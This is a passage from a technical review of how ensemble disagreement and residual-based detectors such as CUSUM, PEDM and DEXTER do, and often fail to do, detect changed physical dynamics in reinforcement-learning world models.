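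Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and from 10,469 to 419 in the worst case. An ensemble can therefore improve predictions even when its members' errors overlap. The overlap does more harm to error detection, because when versions give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to flag it. Ensemble members usually have even more in common than these programs did, since they share an architecture, a training method and training data.

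### Can engineers make the members fail differently?

The simplest change is to train more members. Suppose each member's error varies around the shared bias $b$ with variance $V$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The expected squared error of the ensemble's mean and the expected disagreement are then

$$b^2+V\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad V(1-\rho)\Big(1-\frac1M\Big).$$

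The first expression is a simple case of the bias–variance–covariance decomposition in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. With $b=0$, $\rho=0.9$ and five members, the squared error is $0.92V$ and disagreement is $0.08V$. With infinitely many members, they become $0.9V$ and $0.1V$. Extra members make the estimate of disagreement steadier but do not reduce the bias or the correlated errors. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that adding networks did not reliably improve the ranking of errors.

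In Jiménez and colleagues' experiments, bootstrapping added none of the missing data variance, although it should add some because each member trains on a different sample. Disagreement was slightly lower than in ordinary ensembles on both the synthetic curve and the taxi data. Bootstrapped samples also can't contain anything absent from the original data, so none would include a speed above 2 m/s. Bootstrapping may also reduce accuracy. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, cite several studies in which it harmed deep ensembles, although it nearly always helps ensembles of simpler models.

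Randomised prior functions add a fixed, untrained random function to each member. Training adjusts the rest of the member so that the sum fits the data, but the members' predictions can still differ away from the data. Whether they do depends on the shapes the random functions can take. If the functions are straight lines, a least-squares fit of the linear members cancels them exactly, and all five members still predict about 2.70. If they can bend above 1 m/s, the predictions spread out at 3 m/s and the score rises. The size of the rise depends on the chosen random functions and not on the brake, so the score would rise just as much on a floor without a brake. The method can make an ensemble more cautious where it lacks data, but it wouldn't help on the mixed dry and icy floors, where data are plentiful.

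Engineers can also reward members for differing. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) explains how the identity motivates negative correlation learning, which in one common form gives member $i$ the loss

$$(\mu_i-s')^2-\lambda(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the average of these losses over the members is the squared error of their mean, so no single member has to be accurate. But the reward for differing applies only at the training inputs and does not determine how the members should differ elsewhere. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, a 2023 study of classifiers, found that pushing members apart harmed ensembles of large networks. Most of their predictions were already confident and correct, and the pressure to differ changed those too. When a classifier gives the right class a probability near 1, its prediction can only move away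 from the correct answer. In regression, members can err on both sides of the truth and still have an accurate average, so the harm may be smaller for dynamics models.

Using different architectures or encoders addresses the shared restrictions more directly. Krogh and Vedelsby suggested mixing networks of different shapes, or different kinds of model. If a flexible network that predicts 2.3 m/s replaces one of the linear members that predicted 2.70 m/s, the variance at 3 m/s rises from 0.00004 to 0.026, about 640 times as much. This increase is enough to trigger an alarm, but the flexible network's prediction doesn't account for the brake, and the same alarm would occur without one. Different designs don't guarantee different errors, as the experiment with coding agents shows. A separate encoder helps only if it preserves information that the others discard.

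### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement can also shrink because the networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a simple case in which each member is itself the average of a small ensemble. Enlarging those small ensembles brings the averages closer together. In a regression with four training points, the disagreement between ten such averages fell as the number of networks in each grew from 1 to 64, even far from the data. With 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, grouping them into larger averages slowly reduced the AUROC for detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution.

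A wide network may do something similar internally, because its layers average over many units. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, using wider networks in each successive ensemble. Accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. The AUROC for separating clothing from digits still improved slightly. Because the scores shrank but kept their order, an alarm threshold set on narrow networks could miss cases on wide ones. Kirsch was reproducing an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection got significantly worse on CIFAR-10.

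Masking can recover some of the lost disagreement. Kirsch trained ten masks that each select a different part of one wide network, and treated the parts as an ensemble. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks. This fits the idea that wide networks contain hidden ensembles, but Kirsch notes that other explanations are possible.

Dern and colleagues prove a related result for random feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer is trained. When such models have more features than training points and little or no regularisation, the average of infinitely many equals a single infinitely wide model. The variance among members is then the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the wide model's. It measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, which generally differs from uncertainty due to lack of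 data. Their experiments with ordinary neural networks showed a similar but weaker pattern. If the infinitely wide model predicted 2.70 m/s for the block at 3 m/s, disagreement would measure how far the members' predictions typically are from 2.70 m/s, whether or not there is a brake.

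## Can disagreement notice that familiar states now behave differently?

Ensemble members can also become wrong together after training. If the floor ices over after the five networks have learned to predict the block's motion on a dry floor, all five will be wrong in the same direction at speeds that were common in their training data. Their disagreement at those speeds won't change.

### Why the ice leaves no trace

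After training, the weights are fixed, so each member's prediction, and therefore the ensemble's disagreement $D(x)$, depends only on the model's input $x$. If the true dynamics change, $D(x)$ stays the same at every $x$. The agent's scores will change only if it encounters different inputs or the networks are retrained.

At 0.5 m/s with no push, the members still predict a next speed of 0.45 m/s on average, but on ice it is about 0.495 m/s. The residual of 0.045 m/s is a little over twice the standard deviation that the networks predict (0.02 m/s). If their noise estimate were right, a residual that large would occur by chance about once in 41 steps, so a single one is weak evidence of a change. But on ice the residuals keep the same sign. If the block coasts for three steps, they average 0.0446 m/s, and an average that large would occur by chance only about once in 9,000 sets of three.

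Disagreement can still rise later if the block reaches new speeds on the ice. Under a steady push of 0.1 m/s, a block that starts at 0.5 m/s passes 1 m/s after six steps and 3 m/s after 31 steps, where disagreement is 2,000 times higher. Disagreement then rises because the speed is unfamiliar, not because the floor has changed. If the floor became rougher, so that the 0.9 fell to 0.8, the same push would hold the block at 0.5 m/s indefinitely. The model would overpredict every next speed by 0.05 m/s, and disagreement would never rise.

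During planning, disagreement does not show even this delayed reaction. An imagined rollout starts from the current state and then follows the model's own predictions, so the same start and plan produce the same rollout and the same disagreement on ice as on the dry floor.

The change can also appear in the model's inputs, since many models take in the last few states and actions as well as the current ones. On ice, that history might show a coasting block that lost 1% of its speed in a step instead of 10%. Disagreement could rise because the sequence of speeds is unfamiliar, even though each speed is familiar, but only if the members' predictions depend on the block's past motion.

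### A slippery floor, a shove and a change of light

Khan and Šiljak tested this on DINO-WM, the world model with a frozen image encoder, in Push-T, a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. The predictor receives the encoded images of the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the action. Only the images show the block's position and motion. Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors and used the spread of their predictions as the disagreement score.

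They measured physical error with a probe, a small network that reads the block's position from a latent state. The physical error of a prediction is the distance between the position the probe reads from it and the block's true position. On held-out images, the probe was accurate to 2.7 pixels. The frame is 512 pixels wide, and the block is 120 pixels across.

The main experiment used 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but something changed midway through one of them. The predictors forecast one step at a time from three real frames, so their input could include the effects of the change. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout.

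| Change | Physical error | One-step residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block, from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| 80-pixel shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

Disagreement could not respond to the shove when it happened because the shove was not yet in the input. Two steps later, the input frames showed the displaced block, but disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal value. With a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of unchanged rollouts, disagreement flagged only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor and 3% after the shove. The residual flagged 85% of the shoves.

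A change in lighting, which left the physics the same, raised disagreement by a factor of 1.13, more than any physical change did. But in a smaller check on 30 rollouts, the responses to lighting and friction were indistinguishable, so the difference is uncertain. Making the pusher arm sluggish affected none of the measures, so we can't learn anything about disagreement from that change.

The drop in disagreement on the slippery floor is harder to dismiss. Disagreement normally rose with the distance the block moved (rho 0.57), and the block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, so motion alone should have raised the score. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar displacement, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five groups, at 0.55 to 0.86 times its normal value. Inaccuracy in the probe doesn't explain the rise in physical error, because correcting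 for the probe's bias made the rise larger, at 3.04 times instead of 2.79.

The argument about inputs explains why disagreement didn't have to rise, but not why it fell. One possibility is that a sliding block often has no contact with the pusher. In the training data, a block without contact stays still, so all three predictors may confidently forecast no movement in these scenes. The study did not test this explanation.

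Under normal conditions, the same score was useful one step ahead. It had a correlation of 0.56 with physical error and detected the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 of a rollout. Khan and Šiljak conclude that disagreement measures how difficult a situation is and does not detect new dynamics. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, also warn that disagreement can stay small while a world model's predictions deviate from observations. They base their safety filter on the observed errors instead.

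### Why the predictors missed the sliding block

The encoder might have discarded the evidence, or the predictors might have failed to use it. To find out which, Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier to tell changed rollouts from unchanged ones, using the same three encoded frames that the predictors receive. The classifier detected the slippery floor with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoded frames contained usable evidence. Its AUROC was only 0.60 for contact friction, which suggests that the encoder had lost much of that information.

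They then altered the history. In one version, they replaced the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, the block had travelled a median of 46 pixels across those frames. Even so, the error of the original published predictor fell by 2.5%, the errors of the three new ones rose by only 2% to 3%, and disagreement rose by about 5%. In another version, they took the older frames from a different rollout, which raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors therefore used the older frames, but hardly used the block's motion between them.

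Networks can fit the training data perfectly without learning to estimate speed or friction from a sequence of images. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. The friction was also the same in every recording.

Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would therefore not help, since no statistic of the predictions can reflect information that the predictions don't depend on. That is true if no member's predictions depend on the motion, and starting the networks from different random weights does nothing to change that. But some diversity methods could change what the predictions depend on. For example, if each member included a fixed random function of the whole history, an unusual motion could make the members' predictions diverge. Khan and Šiljak didn't test such an ensemble, but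 list it as a next step.

The results cover one task and one world model. The three predictors were trained for about 5% of the original model's steps on 21% of its episodes, and their error on held-out data was more than twice as high. Measuring every response relative to an unchanged rollout partly corrects for this. The original predictor was similarly insensitive to motion, which supports the explanation. But a single predictor has no disagreement, so the disagreement results come entirely from the three weaker ones. Better-trained predictors might respond differently.

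### What recent history can reveal

The remedy that Khan and Šiljak propose is a model that infers properties such as friction or load from recent experience. Without such experience, the networks trained on a mixture of dry and icy recordings could only predict the average of the two floors. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, write the general rule for a model trained on squared error. If $h$ is the input and $\xi$ stands for the hidden properties, the best prediction of the next latent state $z'$ is

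$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi\mid h)}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[z'\mid h,\xi]\,\big],$$

an average over all the hidden properties that are compatible with the input. A more informative history rules out more of them. One step in which a coasting block slows from 0.5 to 0.495 m/s makes ice about 25,000 times as likely relative to the dry floor, and the best prediction moves almost entirely to the icy value.

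A history in which the block stays at rest gives no information about friction, and one in which it moves slowly gives little. At 0.05 m/s, the average next speeds on the two floors are 0.045 and 0.0495 m/s. The difference is less than half the noise, so a typical step observed on ice is only 1.1 times as likely there as on the other floor.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, using a simulator where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A network trained to estimate drag recovered it almost exactly from recordings of objects gliding freely. The network was less accurate when the finger touched the object for most of the recording, even when given the object's true position and velocity. Mass, by contrast, can be inferred from how much a push changes an object's speed.

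An agent can also act to obtain the evidence. In *IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026), a simulated agent pushes each object three times before predicting how it will respond to a new push. On 512 new objects, these test pushes reduced the error of one-second forecasts by 11.6% to 12.8% compared with the same predictor without them.

Sometimes the current state already contains most of the evidence. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure what remains as predictive headroom, the information that the hidden property $\theta$ adds about the next state once the current state and action are known:

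$$I(\theta;s'\mid s,a).$$

In one of their test environments, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a grid. If every position were equally likely under every wind, knowing the wind would add 0.871 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the states that a randomly moving agent visited, it added only 0.077 nats, largely because the wind's direction could already be inferred from the agent's position. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps raised the figure to 0.723. Similarly, if the block reaches 2 m/s under ordinary pushes, its speed already suggests that it is on ice.

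Headroom matters for testing the proposed remedy because, in an environment with little of it, a model that uses history may do no better than one that doesn't, even if it can infer hidden dynamics. The study measured headroom in three simple simulations with random actions, so it would have to be measured again for a trained policy.

A model can also contain information about the dynamics without using it correctly. In one of Tan and colleagues' models, a linear readout recovered drag almost perfectly while objects were gliding, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would travel farther. In another model, the readout recovered drag much less accurately, but the predicted distances decreased with drag at almost exactly the right rate. A test therefore has to check how predictions change with the dynamics, as Khan and Šiljak did with altered histories, and not only what a readout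 can recover.

### Models that infer the dynamics

Such models already exist for physical states and images. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compresses recent experience into a context vector that helps predict the next state. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used about half a second of states and actions to estimate a compact code for conditions such as terrain and payload. A policy trained in simulation used that code to make a real four-legged robot walk without further training.

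Pinon and colleagues' world model keeps a longer record of the transitions the agent has experienced under the current dynamics, including those from earlier attempts at the task, and summarises them in a 16-number code. Each stored transition includes the residual of a predictor trained on the original dynamics, so the input includes direct evidence of a change. On Push-T with physical properties outside the training range, the model succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 50% for the same model trained on the same data without the memory.

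The predictions depended on the stored experience. In four changed worlds, storing one earlier attempt reduced the median error in the block's predicted final position from 31 to 12 pixels, and storing 150 attempts reduced it to 10. Giving the model a memory recorded under different dynamics lowered its success rate, by as much as 33.5 percentage points when several properties had changed at once.

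The inferred code is still incomplete. A linear readout recovered 84% of the variation in damping between worlds but could not recover friction. The method also assumes that the dynamics stay the same while the memory fills. When the dynamics changed every 25 attempts, the method took about ten attempts to adapt with a memory limited to the last 50 transitions. A robot that has just stepped onto ice would at first infer the dynamics from transitions recorded on the previous floor.

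New kinds of dynamics can be harder for a model to predict than new values of a familiar property. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a world model trained on individual mechanisms had to predict the effects of unfamiliar pairs of mechanisms. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% without context to 69.3% with 256 transitions of context. But when the researchers added an unseen rule that a gate blocks horizontal movement, the model often predicted movement through the gate. Adding context made its accuracy on those cases worse.

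### Does their uncertainty rise when the dynamics change?

A model can adapt to a change without being able to signal that adaptation has failed. Pinon and colleagues' model gives a single code with no measure of uncertainty. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) describes a model that estimates a mean and a variance for the hidden context but uses only the mean after training.

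Even a model that keeps the variance may measure something other than unfamiliar dynamics. *Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios* (2022) treats the hidden property as a Gaussian variable and updates it with Bayes' rule. For one such variable, if the prior variance is $\sigma_0^2$ and observation $n$ has noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the updated variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies

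$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+\sum_n\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

The observed values don't appear in this formula. Suppose an agent estimates the block's speed coefficient, starting with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.9. After four coasting steps from 0.5 m/s, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01 on both the dry floor and the ice. It would fall similarly if the block had a fault that no single coefficient could describe. In a neural version, strange dynamics can affect the variance only if the network assigns larger noise variances to strange transitions.

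Such a variance can help determine whether the agent has gathered enough evidence. In a simple test environment, *Explore the Context* (2021) found that the variance matched how informative the observed transitions were, and used it to choose actions that would reveal more. But the variance can be low even when the model can't represent the new dynamics.

The clearest evidence of a response to changed dynamics comes from a walking robot. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a network to infer a context code from the last 16 steps. The network also takes a random input, so repeated runs on the same history give different codes. The variance of those codes is the uncertainty score. When the score is high, the policy shifts towards cautious behaviour that it learned under simulated disturbances.

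In training, the robot carried at most 3 kg of extra mass. When Queeney and colleagues tested it in simulation with heavier loads, uncertainty rose. After they retrained it with loads of up to 9 kg, uncertainty stayed low across that range, as it should for dynamics that had become familiar. The unfamiliar conditions also included slopes and frozen joints, and across all of them uncertainty was high only at certain moments. An alarm based on it would therefore need to respond to peaks, because an average over time could hide them.

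On the real robot, the full system completed all 15 trials with a 9 kg load, a slippery surface or a ramp onto foam. A policy that inferred the context without an uncertainty score completed two. Most of that difference may come from the training with disturbances. In the hardest simulated conditions, removing the uncertainty-based adjustment lowered the average score only from 0.58 to 0.55, while the policy with neither the adjustment nor the disturbance training scored 0.42. The uncertainty score also describes a policy's context code, and Queeney and colleagues had no dynamics model whose errors they could compare with it.

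*Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2024) compares uncertainty with error. For systems outside its training range, the method avoided combining low uncertainty with unusually high error, which would lead to missed failures. Some predictions had high uncertainty and low error, which would cause false alarms. The paper interprets these uncertainty measures cautiously because the source of the uncertainty was unknown.

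In another suggestive result, Pinon and colleagues gave their model different memories of the same world, each containing five attempts, and compared the resulting codes. Across 32 worlds, the codes varied more where planning succeeded less often (rho −0.63 between consistency and failure). The correlation weakened to −0.47 after they controlled for how far each world differed from the original. An agent could perhaps compute a similar score by splitting its own memory, but the study did not test such a score as a warning signal.

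An ensemble can also take history as input. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a two-legged robot, with several prediction heads on one shared network that takes 16 steps of history. If the shared network discards the evidence of a change, the heads can't disagree about it.

In *Agile Mobility with Rapid Online Adaptation via Meta-learning and Uncertainty-aware MPPI* (2024), Kalaria, Xue and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks for wheeled vehicles that process recent states and actions. They penalised plans on which the networks disagreed, which reduced the average distance from the intended path from 0.33 to 0.22 m in simulation. The penalty prevented sudden errors that arose because the model kept learning during the drive and had recently seen only left turns. Disagreement therefore helped with unfamiliar steering commands, but the result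 doesn't show that it would rise on a newly slippery road. Khan and Šiljak say they would next give a frozen-feature world model a way to infer the dynamics and test whether its disagreement then responds to a changed floor.

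## How well do detectors that compare predictions with outcomes work?

Comparing a block's next observed speed with the model's prediction can reveal ice under the block, which ensemble disagreement cannot do if the block is moving at a familiar speed. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the one-step residual, which is the difference between the predicted and observed outcomes, detected most of the shoves that disagreement missed. To turn residuals into an alarm, engineers need a score for each observed transition and a rule for when to stop the agent.

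### Adding up small errors

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained a network for each state variable to output quantiles of its next value. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the variable should stay below nine times out of ten. Feeding the network random quantile levels produces random samples from its predicted distribution. The network also has a recurrent memory of earlier observations. Five such models each draw eight samples, and the anomaly score is the average absolute distance between the samples $\hat f_t^{(i)}$ and the observation $f_t$:

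$$A_t=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\big\lvert f_t-\hat f_t^{(i)}\big\rvert_1 .$$

If the models had learned the block's motion and noise perfectly, this score would average 0.011 m/s on the dry floor. On ice, at 0.5 m/s with no push, it would average 0.045 m/s.

To decide when to raise an alarm, Danesh and Fern use the cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM), which dates from 1954. It keeps a running total

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+A_t-\nu-k),$$

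where $\nu$ is the average score under normal conditions and $k$ is a small allowance that stops the total from growing by chance. The alarm goes off when $g_t$ passes a threshold.

The rule is most useful for small, lasting changes. Suppose a slight tilt in the floor adds 0.01 m/s to the block's speed at each step, which is no more than the noise. An alarm on any single residual beyond three standard deviations would take about 44 steps to go off. A CUSUM of the signed residuals, with an allowance of 0.005 m/s and a threshold of 0.05 m/s, would take about ten, with fewer false alarms. Danesh and Fern's score loses some of this advantage because it discards the sign of the error, so the tilt would raise it only from 0.011 to 0.014 m/s.

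The detector was tested in seven simulated environments, after training on 10,000 normal trajectories in each. For sensor faults, its AUROC was above 0.97 in six of the seven. For changed dynamics, such as wind, stronger gravity or weaker motors, it was between 0.78 and 0.87. Using five models instead of one raised the average AUROC in every environment, by 0.03 to 0.08.

The alarm usually came three to seven steps after the change, but it also went off on 7% to 17% of normal steps. At ten decisions a second, this means about one false alarm per second. An alarm that went off at random on a tenth of all steps would follow any change after about ten steps on average, so the short delays are weak evidence that the detector responds to the change. Danesh and Fern call for false-alarm rates that are orders of magnitude lower.

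### The closest of many predictions

In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced a detector called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which later studies treat as the standard to beat. It uses the same kind of probabilistic ensemble as PETS, so its predictions depend on the action as well as the state. Each member $m$ draws several samples $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ of the next state, and the score is the squared distance from the observed state to the closest of them:

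$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\big\rVert^2 .$$

PEDM therefore treats a transition as anomalous only if no member predicted anything like it, which makes it good at finding bias that the members share. When the brake slowed the block from 3 to 2.25 m/s, the five linear members had all predicted about 2.70 m/s, so every sample would be far from the actual speed. PEDM is less sensitive when the members disagree. The flexible members predicted speeds from 2.3 to 3.1 m/s, so one of their samples could easily be close to 2.25.

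Overestimated noise has the same effect. Suppose the ensemble predicts a noise level of 0.02 m/s, twice the true level, and each of its five members draws eight samples. On ice, at 0.5 m/s with no push, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 40 samples falls within 0.005 m/s of the observed speed, even though the average prediction is off by 0.045 m/s.

### A limit that the world model computes

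Both detectors need a threshold, and the right value depends on changes that nobody has seen yet. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid choosing one. They use DreamerV2, a world model that summarises past observations and actions in a history vector $h_t$. From the history it predicts the latent state $z_t$, and once the new image $x_t$ arrives it computes a better-informed estimate, $q=p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$. Replacing the history with a blank vector $h_0$ shows what the model would estimate without it. Zollicoffer and colleagues treat an observation as normal as long as

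$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\Vert\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\Vert\,p(z_t\mid h_0)\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\Vert\,p(z_t\mid h_0,x_t)\big).$$

The left side measures how much the prediction from history differed from the full estimate. On the right, the first term is the model's error with neither history nor image, and the second is its error with the image but no history. The right side is therefore how much the image alone reduces the error.

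In a well-trained model under normal conditions, history predicts the latent state well and the image alone is informative, so the left side is small and the right side is large. After a change, history predicts the latent state poorly, so the left side grows. The image may also become harder to interpret, which shrinks the right side. If the image alone gives a worse estimate than a blind guess, the right side is negative. The detector then always raises an alarm, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

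A simplified case shows what sets the limit. If all these distributions were Gaussians with the same variance, each divergence would be proportional to a squared distance from the full estimate, and the condition would be

$$d_{\text{history}}^2+d_{\text{image}}^2\le d_{\text{blind}}^2 .$$

Suppose the latent state is only the block's speed, the blind guess is 0.5 m/s and the image reveals the speed exactly. A block coasting on ice at 0.9 m/s slows to 0.891 m/s, but the history-based prediction is 0.81 m/s. The prediction is off by 0.081 m/s, far less than the blind guess's error of 0.391 m/s, so there is no alarm. The method has no threshold to tune, but the error needed to trigger an alarm depends on how bad a blind guess would be, which has little to do with how much error is acceptable for the task. DreamerV2's latent state contains much more than a single speed, so this example is only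 a rough illustration.

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, then changed the environments to test their detector. Its false alarm rate was at or below 1% throughout, while Danesh and Fern's detector averaged about 30% on the Atari games and robots. When the cars in a road-crossing game became invisible, Zollicoffer and colleagues' detector caught the change almost at once, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. When a boxer lost the use of one arm, detection took 53 steps and the AUROC was 0.71. Stiffer joints in a four-legged robot took 90 to 113 steps to detect, with an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to guessing.

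Gaps in the training data can also set off the alarm. One agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had rarely seen it from the other side. In a test where the real novelty was a goal that no longer worked, the view back through the door set off the alarm. After the agent trained from both sides, detection accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91. Zollicoffer and colleagues caution that the inequality is an approximation that can fail without any novelty.

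### Detectors without a dynamics model

Some changes leave each transition looking ordinary. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) trained agents with random noise in their observations or states, then made the noise correlated over time without changing its strength. A smudge on a camera lens similarly causes the same error repeatedly. PEDM scores each transition separately, and its AUROC averaged only 0.59 for observation noise and 0.57 for state noise.

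Their alternative, DEXTER, has no dynamics model. It takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes hundreds of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It splits the data at random values until each point is alone, and treats points that need few splits as anomalous. DEXTER averages the scores over the state variables. Compared with PEDM and two statistical methods for detecting changes in data streams, DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 tests with correlated noise.

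For ordinary changes to the dynamics, which detector did better depended on the size of the change. Nasvytis and colleagues tested minor and severe versions of five kinds of change on a cart-pole and on Reacher, a simulated arm. DEXTER did better on nine of the ten minor changes (0.71 to 0.76, against 0.59 to 0.82 for PEDM), while PEDM did better on nine of the ten severe ones, usually by a wide margin. For severe changes to the cart-pole, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71.

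*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cuts the hundreds of statistics down to two: the mean of the last ten values, which responds to a lasting shift, and the similarity of the latest value to those before it, which responds to a change in the short-term pattern. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. It beat PEDM in 23 of 24 tests with correlated noise and was usually at least as good as DEXTER. But on four of the five severe changes to Reacher, it scored 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99.

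Simple statistics can therefore beat a dynamics model when a change is subtle or spread over time. Some of these scores are odd, though, because a detector that responds to a change should usually find a larger one easier to detect. DEXTER did better on the minor version than on the severe one for nine of its ten changes, and DEEDEE scored the same on both versions for seven of ten.

Part of the explanation may be that the scores rise during every episode, whether or not anything changes. Both studies label the steps before the change as normal and those after it as anomalous, so a score that rises with time would appear to detect the change.

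### Nine faults in a lunar lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured this effect in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables and four engine commands. They labelled the later part of unchanged episodes as anomalous and computed the AUROC as usual. Five of their eight detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and a sixth reached 0.81, although there was nothing to detect. For their main results, they therefore compared each changed episode with an unchanged one from the same starting seed, at the same time steps.

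Every detector was fitted to 30 normal episodes and tested on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. The faults began at step 166 of at most 500. The average AUROC was 0.87 for PEDM, 0.84 for time-series statistics, 0.73 for kernel density, 0.72 for ensemble disagreement, 0.71 for an autoencoder and 0.65 for Mahalanobis distance. A measure of how quickly similar trajectories diverge scored 0.54, and a plain CUSUM scored 0.50.

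The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalous steps. The delay is measured with a different threshold, set on normal data, and cannot exceed 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
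| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Larger movements at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
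| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Larger movements when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Kernel density did best on the stuck engine because the lander soon drifted into unfamiliar states, and it detected those states rather than the fault itself. For ensemble disagreement, Mittag and colleagues report only averages across the nine faults, most of which also produce unfamiliar inputs that can raise disagreement. Its average of 0.72 therefore doesn't show whether it can detect changed dynamics.

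Delayed observations are hard to detect. Every reading is a real state from up to ten steps earlier, so its density score is normal. Successive readings also follow the lander's normal physics. The only inconsistency is that they reflect earlier engine commands instead of the current ones, and even that disappears if the command has stayed the same. Mittag and colleagues added the delay to finished recordings, so the agent never acted on delayed readings. In a real system it would, and the resulting bad control might make the fault easier to detect.

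The main-engine fault changes only the steps on which that engine fires, but the evaluation counts every step after the onset as anomalous. If the engine fired on 30% of those steps, a detector that caught all of them and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.65. The low score in the table therefore partly reflects the labels. However, PEDM's alarm never went off in any of the 20 episodes, and that failure doesn't depend on how the steps were labelled.

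### Large changes are easier to find

For the fault that enlarges every movement, PEDM's AUROC depends heavily on the size of the change. It was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but 0.61 when they were only 15% larger than normal. A benchmark of large changes can therefore make a detector look reliable without testing it on the small changes that gradual wear would cause.

Some benchmarks test much larger changes. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied or divided physical properties by up to 10 for a cart-pole and 20 for a pendulum, kept the versions in which the agent failed, and reported each method's best results. An ensemble scored 0.993 on a cart-pole whose pole was four times its normal length. Danesh and Fern instead left out changes that made the agent fail soon afterwards,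 because a crash is trivial to detect. Their lower scores for changed dynamics are probably a better guide to how well detectors give early warning.

Detection also depends on how visibly a change affects the agent's observations. All four faults with near-perfect scores in LunarLander alter the readings directly, and Zollicoffer and colleagues' method did best when objects changed their appearance or moved in obviously new ways. Changes in friction, damping and load affect observations only through motion, and these effects can take many steps to build up.

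### Does the alarm come in time?

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise the alarm late. PEDM had the best average AUROC in LunarLander but the longest average delay, 272 steps, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and many scores rose after a fault without reaching that level. For enlarged movements, time-series statistics had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM (0.90) and raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

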